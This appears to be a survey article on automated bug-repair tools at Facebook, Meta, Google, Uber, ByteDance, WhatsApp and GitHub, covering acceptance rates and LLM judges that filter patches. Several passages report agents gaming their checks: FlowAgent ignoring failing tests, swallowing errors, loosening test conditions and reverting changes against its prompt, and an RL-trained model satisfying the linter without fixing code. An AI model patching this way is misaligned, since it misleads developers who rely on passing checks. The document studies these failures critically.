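The engineer sees one suggestion and can accept or reject it with a click. A later article, *AI in Software Engineering at Facebook* (Bader, Kim and colleagues, 2021), explains that showing only one suggestion limits the engineer's mental effort. It also says that a person must confirm every fix, because the ranking is statistical and Infer's checks don't guarantee that a fix is correct.

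### Exact matches and accepted suggestions

Bader and colleagues first tested Getafix on 1,268 past fixes for six types of warning. For each type, they split the fixes into ten parts and had Getafix predict each part after training on the other nine. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the engineer's fix exactly, including comments and most white space.

For null warnings, Getafix's top suggestion matched the engineer's fix in 94 of 804 cases (12%). For a warning about an inefficient way of creating number objects, it matched in 91%, because engineers nearly always fix that problem in one of a few ways. Null warnings have many possible fixes, and some of those fixes contain details that Getafix couldn't be expected to guess, such as the wording of an error message. The size of the fix matters too. In another experiment on about 200 null fixes that changed fewer than five lines,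 Facebook reported exact matches in about 25% of cases.

Getafix did much better with engineers. In its first three months of use, they dealt with about 250 null warnings that came with a suggestion, and accepted the suggestion for 106 of them (42%). The rest show what they preferred instead:

| What the engineer did | Share of warnings |
|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion | 42% |
| Wrote a custom fix | 19% |
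| Used a pattern that Getafix knew but had not ranked first | 10% |
| Added an assertion that the value is never null | 10% |
| Removed the code that caused the warning | 10% |
| Wrote a different fix with the same effect | 9% |

Bader and colleagues say the gap between 12% and 42% arises because engineers will often accept any of several good fixes, whereas only one counted as correct in the offline test. The two figures also cover different sets of warnings. The offline test included every fix in the data, while engineers saw only suggestions that had passed a second run of Infer.

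The 42% also leaves out warnings that engineers never fixed. The introduction to the Getafix paper describes it as the share of all suggested fixes that developers accept, but the detailed results and the 2021 article both count only warnings that engineers dealt with. If many engineers ignored both the warning and the suggestion, they accepted less than 42% of the suggestions they were shown.

Results for two other Infer warnings, which flag fields and function results that may be null although the code doesn't declare that they can be, suggest how large the difference might be. The reported acceptance rate for Getafix's suggestions was around 60%. When Getafix showed a suggestion, engineers fixed 62% of one type of warning and 59% of the other. If the acceptance rate is also a share of fixed warnings, rather than of all suggestions shown, engineers accepted only a little over a third of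 the suggestions they saw.

Showing engineers a suggestion seems to have led them to fix more of these warnings. According to Facebook, the share they fixed rose from 56% to 62% for one type and from 51% to 59% for the other. The Getafix paper gives different increases, 12% and 4%, and estimates that engineers fixed about 80 more warnings a month across the two types. Neither account describes a randomised comparison, so other changes during the period may explain part of the increase.

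The 9% who wrote a different fix with the same effect cared about more than how the code behaved. Some took Getafix's suggestion but reversed the condition and swapped the two outcomes. Others merged a new `if` statement into an existing one. Bader and colleagues concluded that fixes have to look natural to the people who maintain the code, down to the white space. An engineer who has to rewrite a correct suggestion gains little from one-click acceptance.

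### Fixes that only silence the analyser

An engineer can respond to a null warning in two ways. If the value might be missing, the code needs to handle that case. If the engineer knows that it can't be missing, perhaps because of a rule that Infer can't detect, they can add an assertion that the value is never null. The assertion removes the warning, but if the engineer is wrong, the code still has no way to handle the missing value.

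Engineers often used assertions, so Getafix could have learned to suggest them. Bader and colleagues removed assertion patterns before deployment, along with patterns that only delete code, because both kinds produced many candidates that were hard to rank. The team also didn't want to encourage engineers to suppress warnings.

Infer couldn't have filtered out these fixes, because it checked only whether the warning had gone. An assertion or a deletion passes that check even if it is a bad idea. The same weakness affects an experiment in which Facebook ran Getafix on about 2,000 null warnings in Instagram's code. Facebook reported that it successfully patched 1,077 of them (53%), but it counted a patch as successful if the code compiled and the warning disappeared, without requiring an engineer to judge the fix correct.

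Withholding assertions probably lowered Getafix's acceptance rate. Engineers added an assertion themselves in about 25 of the 250 cases, and some might well have accepted the same line as a suggestion. But an assertion is only as reliable as the engineer's reason for believing it, and Getafix could not provide that reason. With a one-click suggestion, an engineer could have silenced the warning without checking whether the value could be null.

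## Language-model repair agents in company use

Getafix could suggest only the kinds of edits that engineers had made before. Language models removed that limit, and since 2023 several companies have shown their developers patches written by these models. The companies' published overall acceptance rates range from about 10% to 86%. Engineers accepted about a quarter of the patches from Meta's Engineering Agent, which tries to fix almost any failing test, and Meta has explained in some detail why they rejected the rest.

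### How Meta's Engineering Agent works

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts from a test that fails in code that has already landed. A rule-based program, the Test Failure Management Bot, tries to weed out tests that fail at random. It then searches recent changes for the one that broke the test and assigns the failure to an engineer. The agent attempts a fix in the background.

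A version of Meta's Llama model reads the error message and the function calls that led to the failure. It writes brief reasoning, picks one tool, reads the result and repeats. Most of its 15 tools search or read code, and two look up the details of a task or an earlier change. One edits a file by passing instructions to a second model, which writes the new code. The others run the tests or end the session.

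The agent has no terminal, so unlike SWE-agent it can't run arbitrary commands. It has no tool for installing software or merging its own patch, and its test tool runs only the tests that the bot selected. A time limit and a cap on steps end sessions that aren't making progress. Because the agent can do so little else, almost any mistake it makes ends up in the patch, where a reviewer may see it.

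Meta's agent receives error reports from static analysers and tests as it works. On 123 past failures, it got the failing tests to pass in 28.5% of cases without this feedback and in 42.3% with it. With test results alone, the rate was slightly higher, at 43.9%, but more of those sessions ran into errors, so Meta kept both.

A patch has to pass three checks before anyone sees it. First, the test that was failing must pass. Second, another language model, the judge, compares the patch with examples of acceptable and unacceptable patches, and the system discards the patch if the judge rejects it. Finally, Meta's continuous integration system builds the patched code and runs tests across the parts of the codebase the patch affects. The reviewer then receives the patch, the test results and a link to a record of every step the agent took.

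### Rollout and acceptance

Meta first ran the agent on 10% of test failures, then on 50%, and then on all of them. Early on, the team also checked random samples of the patches by hand to see whether they solved the problem. A gradual rollout limits how many engineers see bad patches while the team looks for faults that the offline trial missed. That trial included only failures that engineers had fixed by changing the source code, so it couldn't show what the agent would do when the test itself was wrong. Maddila and colleagues don't say how good the sampled patches had to be before Meta expanded the rollout.

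From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and landed 405, which is 25.5% of those published and 31.5% of those reviewed. A patch counted as reviewed if an engineer accepted it, commented on it or asked for changes, so the reviewed count excludes patches that an engineer read and closed without responding.

Maddila and colleagues suggest that more patches might have landed if more reviewers had been available. That is probably true of some, but engineers may have skipped the other 304 patches because they looked wrong or arrived too late, in which case reviewing them would have added little. The paper also doesn't report how many failures the agent attempted or how many patches the checks discarded, so readers can't calculate what share of Meta's test failures the agent fixed.

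### What Meta changed after engineers commented

The team sorted a sample of 100 comments from engineers by theme:

| What the comment was about | Comments |
|---|---|
| Someone had already fixed the test, or it failed only at random | 47 |
| The patch was partly right and still useful | 19 |
| The agent didn't know how the code was used in production | 11 |
| Quick approval, thanks or surprise | 8 |
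| The reviewer didn't know the code | 6 |
| The agent undid the original change, or edited the source when the test was wrong | 6 |
| The patch failed linters or other tools that the agent hadn't run | 3 |

The engineers who commented weren't a random sample, so these counts aren't failure rates. Still, the counts suggest that many patches failed to land for reasons unrelated to code quality.

Meta made three changes to deal with the largest group. The system now runs the test before the agent starts, to confirm that it fails reliably. The agent works in a container with a more consistent setup, which makes the failure easier to reproduce. If an engineer has already attached a change to the task, the system doesn't publish the agent's patch. The first and third changes are forms of abstention.

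Some reviewers passed patches on to colleagues or other departments because they didn't know the code. One wrote, "I have no context on this so probably can't review it." Meta rewrote the titles and descriptions of the patches to make the agent's reasoning easier to follow, and worked with other teams on incentives for reviewing AI-generated code. Incentives can get more patches reviewed, but an engineer who doesn't know what the code is for will still struggle to spot an overfitting patch.

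Some of the agent's patches just undid the engineer's change, like SapFix's unpopular reversions. Meta now compares each patch with the change that broke the test and fails patches that largely reverse it. A patch that disables the new feature in some other way might still get through.

In other cases, the test was out of date. If an engineer deliberately rewords a message and a test still expects the old wording, the right fix is to edit the test. Meta added a setting that lets the agent edit test files in selected cases, to see how this affected the share of patches that land. This is risky because the agent can change the test used to judge its patch.

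In response to the complaints about linters, Meta identified several checks the agent could run before publishing. Maddila and colleagues describe no remedy for missing production context. In one case, the agent would have removed a flag that a live program still used, and it could not have learned this from the test failure.

Partly correct patches helped engineers find the fault or start a discussion about the right fix. The acceptance rate doesn't reflect this benefit when the engineer then writes a separate fix. The paper doesn't report whether any of the changes raised the rate.

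### Google's agent for changes in progress

At Google, an agent called FlowAgent runs when a test fails on a change that an engineer hasn't merged yet. Google launched it across the company in October 2025, and *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The agent uses a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google trained further on its own code. It works in a sandbox, where it can search, build, test, edit and delete files, and must finish within 100 tool calls and 30 minutes.

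| Stage | Changes | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had failing tests | 2,567,829 | |
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 | 30.4% |
| FlowAgent found a fix that passed | 421,818 | 53.9% |
| Google posted the fix | 295,508 | 70.1% |
| A developer previewed it | 65,069 | 22.0% |
| A developer applied it | 28,554 | 43.9% |

Developers applied a fix on 9.7% of the changes where Google had posted one, and on 43.9% of the changes where they had looked at the fix. The first drop in the table is mostly deliberate, because FlowAgent skips changes made by automated tools, changes of more than 1,000 lines or 100 files, and tests that were already failing or are known to fail at random.

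The 9.7% figure understates how good the fixes were. Before the launch, three experienced developers judged that FlowAgent had produced a correct fix for 131 of 195 randomly chosen failures (67%). These reviewers didn't own the code, so they may have misjudged some fixes. But if the reviewers were roughly right, most of the fixes that developers never applied would have worked.

Many fixes came too late. Half of Google's developers edit their change within 27 minutes of a test failure, and a quarter within 7. FlowAgent typically needs about 10 minutes to find a fix. In 126,310 cases, the developer had already edited or submitted the change by then, and Google dropped the fix. Other developers read a fix, agreed with it and typed it in themselves, which didn't count as applying it. Developers applied fixes more often when they previewed them in their code editor (60%) than in the review tool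 (38%), perhaps because they could adjust them in the editor.

Some of FlowAgent's bad fixes resembled those of early repair tools. It marked failing tests as ignored and wrapped a check in code that caught and ignored the error. In one test that should have expected exactly three messages, it loosened the condition to "more than two". It also undid developers' changes, as Meta's agent had. Each of these patches passed because FlowAgent can edit tests.

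According to Ziftci and colleagues, FlowAgent sometimes reverted changes or commented out tests despite clear instructions in its prompt not to. They are adding a separate check for both before a developer sees the fix. Meta had also concluded that it needed a check outside the agent.

### Data races at Uber

Uber's Dr.Fix handles one kind of bug, the data race, in which two tasks use the same piece of memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. As with the race condition that a SapFix patch may have hidden, the outcome depends on timing. The most common kind that Dr.Fix repaired arises when a new task accidentally shares a variable with the code that started it. In the Go language, the repair can be as small as a colon:

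```go
err = loadProfile()    // writes to the variable that both tasks share
err := loadProfile()   // gives the new task a variable of its own
```

Finding where to fix a data race is harder than making the fix. *DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Uber's developers took an average of 11 days to close a data-race ticket.

Dr.Fix gives the language model no tools. Ordinary software picks out the functions involved in a data race and looks for a similar race among 272 that Uber's experts have fixed. To find a good match, it strips the code down to the shared variables and the commands that start or coordinate tasks. The model receives the faulty code, usually with the old example and its fix, and writes a patch. Dr.Fix then runs every test in the patched packages 1,000 times with Go's race detector switched on, because a race may show up in only a few runs.

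Over 18 months, Dr.Fix produced patches for 224 of 404 races (55%). Developers accepted 193 of these patches (86%), covering 48% of all the races, though eight needed small edits first. Developers rejected the rest because they were hard to read, because a broader rewrite made more sense, or because they were wrong despite passing the tests.

All 404 were races that Uber could reproduce. Uber's detector finds between 5 and 15 new races a day, or at least 2,700 in 18 months, so Dr.Fix's results cover only a small part of them. Dr.Fix also isn't allowed to change more than two files. When Behrang and colleagues tested it on another set of old races, about a fifth of those it failed to fix needed changes in more files than that.

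Acceptance may also be weaker evidence of correctness here than it seems. In a survey about Dr.Fix, 14 of the 21 developers who responded said they needed help with data races. A reviewer who couldn't have written the fix may approve it largely because the tests passed.

### Lint warnings at ByteDance and WhatsApp

A linter is a static analyser that looks for style problems and common mistakes. ByteDance's BitsAI-Fix resolves the warnings that linters raise when a developer proposes a change. Like Dr.Fix, it gives the model a fixed selection of code and no tools. It applies the model's patch and reruns the linter, retrying up to three times if the warning is still there.

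Li, Long and colleagues (2025), in *BitsAI-Fix*, report that developers have adopted fixes for more than 12,000 warnings, but not how many fixes the system offered. They also report an accuracy rate of about 85%, which in the offline test means that the patched code compiled and the linter no longer flagged it. Senior engineers who checked fixes in production found a similar rate.

ByteDance began with a small pilot and extended the tool to nearly all active code once it had met preset targets. During the pilot, the team found that clicks on the "Adopt" button were a poor measure of adoption, because developers preferred to make the edit in their own editors. The team now counts a fix as adopted only if the developer's final change contains all of it. This measure can still credit the tool with fixes that developers would have written anyway, because many lint warnings have one obvious repair.

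*WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare comparison across kinds of bug. It describes a system at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, that used one workflow for 11 kinds of lint warning. The system sent the model a short extract of code, then ran the linter, the compiler and some tests on the result. Among patches that nobody edited, the share that was merged ranged from 9% to 100% across the kinds of warning.

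Patches that replaced an unsafe library in WhatsApp's server code landed 83% of the time. Patches that moved Android code to an internal function, which required the model to infer extra information about each call, landed 31% of the time. Two of the warnings concern labels that state which thread a function should run on. Patches landed 58% of the time when a label was missing and 13% of the time when it was wrong, but these rates are based on only 17 and 8 landed patches.

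### Security fixes from GitHub and Google DeepMind

GitHub's Copilot Autofix proposes repairs for security alerts, many of them from GitHub's analyser, CodeQL. GitHub's *Found means fixed* reports that, in a trial from May to July 2024, developers who committed an automatic fix took a median of 28 minutes, compared with an hour and a half for manual fixes. The 28-minute median covers only developers who used the suggested fix, so it doesn't measure how many declined it.

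GitHub's customers can see on a dashboard how many alerts their developers fixed with suggestions. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) changed how it calculates these figures and applied the new method to past data. A company comparing a rate it recorded before that month with a later one could therefore mistake a change in counting for a change in the tool. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) introduces a version that explores the codebase, reruns the analysis to confirm that the alert is gone, and opens a draft pull request. The announcement gives no acceptance rate.

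CodeMender, from Google DeepMind, repairs security vulnerabilities and uses a wider range of checks, including fuzzing, which runs a program on many unusual inputs, and a model that compares the old and new code for unintended differences. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, report that open-source projects accepted 72 of its fixes in six months. Researchers reviewed every patch before sending it, but Popa and Flynn don't say how many the researchers held back or how many the projects refused.

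Google opened CodeMender to customers as a preview in July 2026. It can now build an attack and run it in a sandbox to prove that a vulnerability is real (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*). Developers still have to approve each patch. The announcement quotes satisfied customers but doesn't report how often they accept the fixes.

### Why acceptance rates differ

| System | Kind of bug | Oracle before the developer's review | Accepted | Out of |
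|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.Fix (Uber) | Data races | Tests with a race detector, 1,000 runs | 86% | 224 patches sent for review |
| WhatsCode (WhatsApp) | 11 kinds of lint warning | Linter, compiler, some tests | 9% to 100%, by kind | Published patches that nobody edited |
| Engineering Agent (Meta) | Failing tests in merged code | Failing test, model judge, continuous integration | 25.5% | 1,589 published patches |
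| FlowAgent (Google) | Failing tests in unmerged changes | Failing tests, which the agent can edit | 9.7% | 295,508 changes with a posted fix |
| BitsAI-Fix (ByteDance) | Lint warnings | Linter | Over 12,000 fixes | Not published |
| Copilot Autofix (GitHub) | Security alerts | Repeat of the original analysis | Not published | Not published |
| CodeMender (Google DeepMind) | Security vulnerabilities | Program analysis, tests, model judge, researchers | 72 fixes | Not published |

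Model strength doesn't explain the order of the rates. Dr.Fix reached 86% with GPT-4 Turbo, an older and weaker model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which FlowAgent used to reach 9.7%. A race detector also tests for the exact fault that Dr.Fix has to remove, whereas a failing test can't show whether the code or the test is wrong.

But these two systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show much. A data-race ticket stayed open for 11 days on average, so Dr.Fix usually had time to propose a fix before a developer wrote one. FlowAgent often had less than half an hour. Nearly half the comments on Meta's agent concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that failed at random, so developers had reason to decline those patches even when the code was right.

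WhatsApp's figures are better evidence, because the workflow stayed the same while the kind of bug changed. They also show that a narrow bug class and an automatic oracle don't guarantee high acceptance. All 11 kinds of warning were narrow, and a linter checked every patch, yet acceptance for some was around 10%. Acceptance seems to depend on how far the rule behind the warning determines the repair. A linter can confirm that a thread label is consistent with the code around it, but choosing the right thread may depend on what the developer intended. Getafix had shown the same pattern, matching engineers' fixes far more often for warnings with only a few sensible repairs. Mao and colleagues add that organisational factors, such as who owns the code, mattered as much as technical ability.

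In Uber's offline tests, giving Dr.Fix examples helped more than switching to a newer model. With GPT-4o, Dr.Fix found passing patches for 47% of 403 old data races without examples, and for 66% when it could retrieve examples by their skeletons. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview, released four months later, raised the rate from 66% to 73%. A larger jump between models might have reversed the result, and the tests measured only whether patches passed, not whether developers accepted them.

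A team at ByteDance used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to fix lint warnings, rewarding patches that compiled and cleared the warning. The share of test warnings it solved rose from 54% to 85%, compared with 73% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. This training was possible because the team targeted a narrow class of bug, for which the linter could grade each attempt automatically. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model learns to satisfy the linter instead of fixing the code properly, so they added developers' own fixes to the training data. They also penalised unnecessary edits, after which the share of patches with redundant changes fell from 7.6% to 1.7%.

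Better models may instead widen the range of bugs a system can handle. SapFix and the Engineering Agent landed almost the same share of the patches they showed engineers, but SapFix handled only null-pointer crashes, while the agent handled test failures of every kind. On the evidence so far, the kind of bug predicts acceptance better than the model does. To separate the two effects, a company would have to run two models in the same system and compare how many patches its developers accept. None of these companies has published such a trial.

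### Old models and missing defects

All the named models behind the acceptance rates in the table are now out of date. GPT-4 Turbo and the Llama models that Meta used date from 2024 or earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. Ziftci and colleagues expect newer models to succeed in many of the cases where FlowAgent gave up. The 2026 versions of Copilot Autofix and CodeMender can use newer models, but they have no published acceptance rates. The published rates are therefore better evidence of how developers respond to patches than of what current models can repair.

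The reports also omit how long developers spent reading patches they then rejected, and several omit the number of bugs attempted. Most seriously, none of them gives the number of accepted patches that later caused a failure, needed another fix or were reverted.

Companies can collect this information. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) gives relative rates of reversions and production incidents for changes that passed through an automated reviewer. In public repositories, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a verified follow-up fix from a developer or agent within 30 days. Uber is especially well placed to count how many of the 193 races came back, because it already runs its race detector every day and gives each race a stable identifier.

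## Offline trials of filters at Google and Meta

A company can learn what its reviewers missed by counting the accepted patches that later fail. Google and Meta have also tried to filter out bad patches before reviewers see them. Developers spend time reading each bad patch, and those who see too many may stop trusting the good ones.

Both companies tested their filters offline on patches whose quality they could check, so they could count the good patches a filter discarded. That count is usually unavailable in live use because nobody reviews discarded patches.

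### How many of Passerine's patches were right

Passerine is a simple repair agent that can search code, read and edit files, and run tests. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran it on 178 bugs that Google's engineers had already fixed. Passerine used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, and had 20 attempts at each bug. The researchers then read the plausible patches and counted a patch as valid if it did the same thing as the engineers' fix.

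| Who or what reported the bug | Bugs | At least one plausible patch | At least one valid patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Test-order analyser | 50 | 68% | 24% |
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |

A sanitizer checks a program as it runs and reports faults such as data races or the use of uninitialized memory. The test-order analyser finds tests whose results depend on which other tests ran first.

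Passerine found plausible patches for 34 of the test-order bugs, but for 22 of those bugs none of the patches was valid. Each bug report listed one order in which a test failed, and the check ran only that order. Suppose test B creates a user account and test A logs in to it, so A fails if it runs first. A patch could move the creation of the account from B to A. The tests would then pass in the reported order, but B would fail whenever it ran before A. Rondon and colleagues suggest trying more orders, which would remove some of these patches without using a model to judge them.

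The gap was smaller for bugs reported by people, of which 20 had a plausible patch and 14 had a valid one. The tests for these bugs were stricter because engineers had written them to check the real fix, and Passerine had no access to them. A company has no such test for a bug that nobody has fixed, so more wrong patches would get through in live use.

The percentages are also generous because one valid patch among 20 counts as a success, even though a developer would still have to find it.

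A filter might identify attempts that will fail from the bug report or from the record of the attempt. Among attempts that produced no plausible patch, Passerine had edited the right file in 53.8% of those on machine-reported bugs, but in only 3.5% of those on bugs reported by people. Machine reports usually explain how to reproduce the fault, while people often leave this out, so the report alone may be enough to identify a hopeless attempt. The record can also help, because on bugs reported by people, 66% of failed attempts never ran a test, compared with 13% of successful ones.

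### Google's two filters

Google later built one filter that runs before the agent starts and another that runs after it finishes. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) tested them on 174 bugs reported by people, again with 20 attempts per bug. By then Passerine ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The first filter is abstention. Google gives a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the bug's title and description, a list of the agent's tools, and five guidelines on what makes a bug easy to fix, including whether the report points to the faulty code and whether the fix is likely to be small. Google prompts the model to answer with one word, "success" or "failure", and starts the agent only if the model assigns "success" a probability of at least 50%.

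The check takes little compute because the model is given no code, but this also makes the result depend as much on the quality of the report as on the difficulty of the bug. Reports that passed averaged 1,239 characters, and those that failed averaged 772. An easy bug with a two-line report may therefore get no repair attempt.

The second filter, validation, has five steps:

1. Google builds the patched code and runs the tests that depend directly on the changed files. If the bug came with a reproduction test, Google runs that instead.
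2. It discards any attempt in which the agent's own last test run failed.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report and the original version of the files that the agent edited. Without seeing the patch, it writes a *fix specification*, a description of what a correct fix should do.
4. A second call to the model checks the patch against the specification, the bug report and the test results. It decides whether the bug is fixed and explains why. Google derives a confidence score from the probabilities of the words in a favourable answer.
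5. Google keeps either every patch the judge approved or only those with the highest scores.

The specification seems to matter a good deal. Among bad patches that had passed the build and regression tests, the judge with a specification rejected 58%, while a version that had no specification and read the full record of the agent's work rejected only 7%. The long record may also have made the second judge worse, so the missing specification may not explain the whole gap. Even with a specification, only 30% of the patches that the judge approved passed the hidden test for the bug, so Google also tried keeping just the top quarter or the top tenth of patches by score.

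### From 174 bugs to 12

The success rate in this table is the average chance that a randomly picked remaining patch for a bug passes the hidden test. Multiplying it by the number of bugs left gives the expected number of fixes if a developer receives one patch per bug, and the rest of those bugs are the expected misses. In the first two rows, the misses include attempts that produced no patch.

| Filters | Bugs left | Success at one attempt | Expected fixes | Expected misses |
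|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | 154 |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% | 8 | 31 |
| Abstention, then any patch the judge approves | 33 | 29% | 10 | 23 |
| Abstention, then the top quarter by score | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| Abstention, then the top tenth by score | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

The strictest setting removes 148 of the 154 misses but also loses 14 of the 20 fixes. Abstention causes most of that loss. Passerine fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, and the published rates imply that abstention kept only about 17 of those 47.

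Keeping only the top quarter by the judge's score halves the misses that remain after abstention. The expected number of fixes doesn't fall, because the judge picks out better patches from the 20 attempts at each bug, but Google has to pay for those attempts.

Abstention still improves results when combined with the judge. Among the top tenth of patches, 29% succeeded with validation alone, compared with 53% with both filters. This gain is surprising at first because the judge also reads the bug report. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that a model is more likely to conclude that a bug is fixed when it sees a finished patch.

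The 53% is a rough figure because it represents only about six bugs out of 12, and two more or fewer would move it to two-thirds or one-third. It also counts patches that passed a test, whether or not they were correct. Google's researchers say that passing closely matches correctness for bugs like these, but in the earlier Passerine trial, 6 of the 20 human-reported bugs with a plausible patch had no valid patch.

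### Null-pointer bugs and data races

Google also tried validation on 198 null-pointer crashes that its agent had attempted to repair in live use. It skipped abstention because each crash report included a stack trace, the list of calls that led to the crash. Code owners judged the patches, and the researchers judged those that no owner had reviewed. Patches that passed the build and regression tests had a 0.38 chance of being acceptable, compared with 0.62 for the top tenth by score. Filtering by the judge's yes-or-no verdict made little difference. Cambronero and colleagues calculated these rates afterwards from collected patches, so the 0.62 is a prediction, not a measurement, of how developers would respond to the strict setting.

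On 50 sanitizer bugs, all with reproduction tests, the same setting raised the rate from 0.50 to 0.62, but it did not change the rate for the 17 data races among them. Patches that passed the reproduction test were about 3.1 times as likely to be right as unfiltered patches. Adding the judge lowered this ratio to between 2.4 and 3.0, depending on the cut-off.

The researchers' hypothesis involves locks, which make tasks take turns. Adding a lock removes the race, passes the test and does what the bug report asks. But a lock around too much code keeps other tasks waiting, and a Google developer may refuse the patch for that reason. Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and there were only 17 bugs. If the hypothesis is right, the judge would need to know how much waiting Google developers consider acceptable, which a race report doesn't include.

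For sanitizer bugs, Google could also show developers more patches. Any four patches that passed the reproduction test had a 0.74 chance of including at least one correct patch, which was better than the judge achieved. The developer would have to read up to four patches and recognise the correct one.

### Meta's judge

The judge in Meta's Engineering Agent is a smaller Llama-based model that sees ten examples of each kind of patch and gives a reason before its verdict. Meta tested it on 244 of the agent's patches that engineers had already labelled:

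| Engineers' label | Judge let through | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 46 | 11 | 57 |
| Unacceptable | 115 | 72 | 187 |
| Total | 161 | 83 | 244 |

Of the 83 patches the judge rejected, 72 (87%) were unacceptable. But it failed to reject most of the unacceptable patches. Of the 161 patches it passed, only 46 (29%) were acceptable, compared with 23% before filtering.

The class labels in Maddila and colleagues' results table appear to be swapped. The table lists the precision of 0.867 beside the acceptable class, but they write in the text that it applies to unacceptable patches, which agrees with the counts. Anyone who looked only at the table would get a much better impression of the judge, concluding that 87% of the patches it approves are good.

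Meta wanted a judge that seldom rejects good patches, and its judge met that goal. Such a judge removes some of the worst patches but leaves most of the screening to reviewers, who landed only about a quarter of the patches they received in production.

### Newer models as judges

Researchers tested newer models as judges of code in 2026, and many wrong patches still got through.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge patches that 35 versions of one coding agent had written for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models saw the bug report and the patch but couldn't run anything. For the typical agent version, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66%. GPT-6 Sol also rejected more of the patches that had passed: 22%, compared with 10% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13% for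 GPT-5 mini.

On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the weaker half. Stronger agents make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes look more like correct code.

Some of these acceptances may have been right. Another model, GPT-5.5, reviewed a sample of 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, comparing them with the developers' fixes. It judged 41 of them correct despite the test results. Allowing for such test errors lowered the judges' average rates of false acceptance by only two to four percentage points, although GPT-5.5 may make some of the same mistakes as the judges.

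A company's own tests would stop many of the patches in Li's trial. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied the harder case of patches that had already passed such tests. They had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches for Django, of which 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to stricter tests that Yu and colleagues had built, with some labels corrected by hand. The models could read the whole codebase and run their own tests.

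The strongest of the three, Opus 5.5, accepted 37 of the 55 wrong patches at its lowest effort setting, 26 at medium and 25 at high. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches at any setting. Haiku 5.5, a much cheaper model, accepted 28 of the wrong patches at high effort, for about 8% of the cost of Opus at medium. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software has a reviewer of this kind check every change, so the result does not favor their own product.

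The strict tests explain part of this result. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks. Only six patches clearly broke a stated requirement, and Opus accepted one of those at medium or high effort. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that a good model catches most patches that clearly break a stated requirement and has trouble when the report doesn't specify the behavior being tested.

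Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, but in 111 of those reviews the written comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. A company that keeps only the verdicts loses this information. Passing the comments on to the human reviewer would take almost no effort.

Judges can also err by rejecting correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed short pieces of Verilog, a language for designing chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty pieces, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. One company's error rates for a judge are therefore a poor guide to another's, especially if the companies use different programming languages.

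### Noise against bugs fixed

Every filter in these trials rejected some good patches, and stricter settings rejected more. When Google's agent had produced a patch that passed the hidden test, the judge approved it 54% of the time. Showing developers only the top quarter of patches by score would have included it 36% of the time, and showing only the top tenth would have included it 16% of the time.

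Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad patch does compared with losing a good one. Meta's judge removed 72 bad patches and lost 11 good ones. If an engineer needs ten minutes to read and reject a bad patch, the judge breaks even when writing a lost fix by hand takes about 65 minutes longer than reviewing the generated one. It therefore saves time on quick fixes but not on bugs that take a day, unless the bad patches would have made engineers stop using the tool. None of these trials measured that effect on trust, although both companies give it as one of their main reasons for filtering.

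So using one cut-off for every kind of bug is probably a mistake. Google's results also support this, since the judge helped a lot with null-pointer crashes but not at all with data races.

A company also has to keep measuring the judge's error rates as the agent changes. When Li corrected a judge's scores for a new version of an agent using the judge's error rates on the previous version, the average error in the comparison between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. After each upgrade, someone would need to label a fresh sample of patches, including some that the filter had discarded.

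### When the judge makes the agent's mistake

A cut-off can't filter out a wrong patch when the judge is confident in it for the same reason that the agent got it wrong. In one of Google's bugs, test runs from a tool called the Test Sequencer needed to link to a different results page, but the bug report didn't specify how the code should recognise these runs. The agent guessed from existing test files that they had a field called `archive_file`, whereas the real fix looked for `ts_version`.

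The model that wrote the fix specification made the same guess, stating that `archive_file` was the designated sign of a Test Sequencer run. The judge approved the patch because it matched the specification exactly. The agent, the specification writer and the judge all used Gemini 2.5 Pro and worked from the same incomplete report. Ahmed and colleagues had found the same weakness in tests that a model writes for its own patches.

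Using a different model as the judge might seem the obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 review and revise each other's solutions to programming problems, as well as their own:

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong solutions fixed | Right solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
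| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
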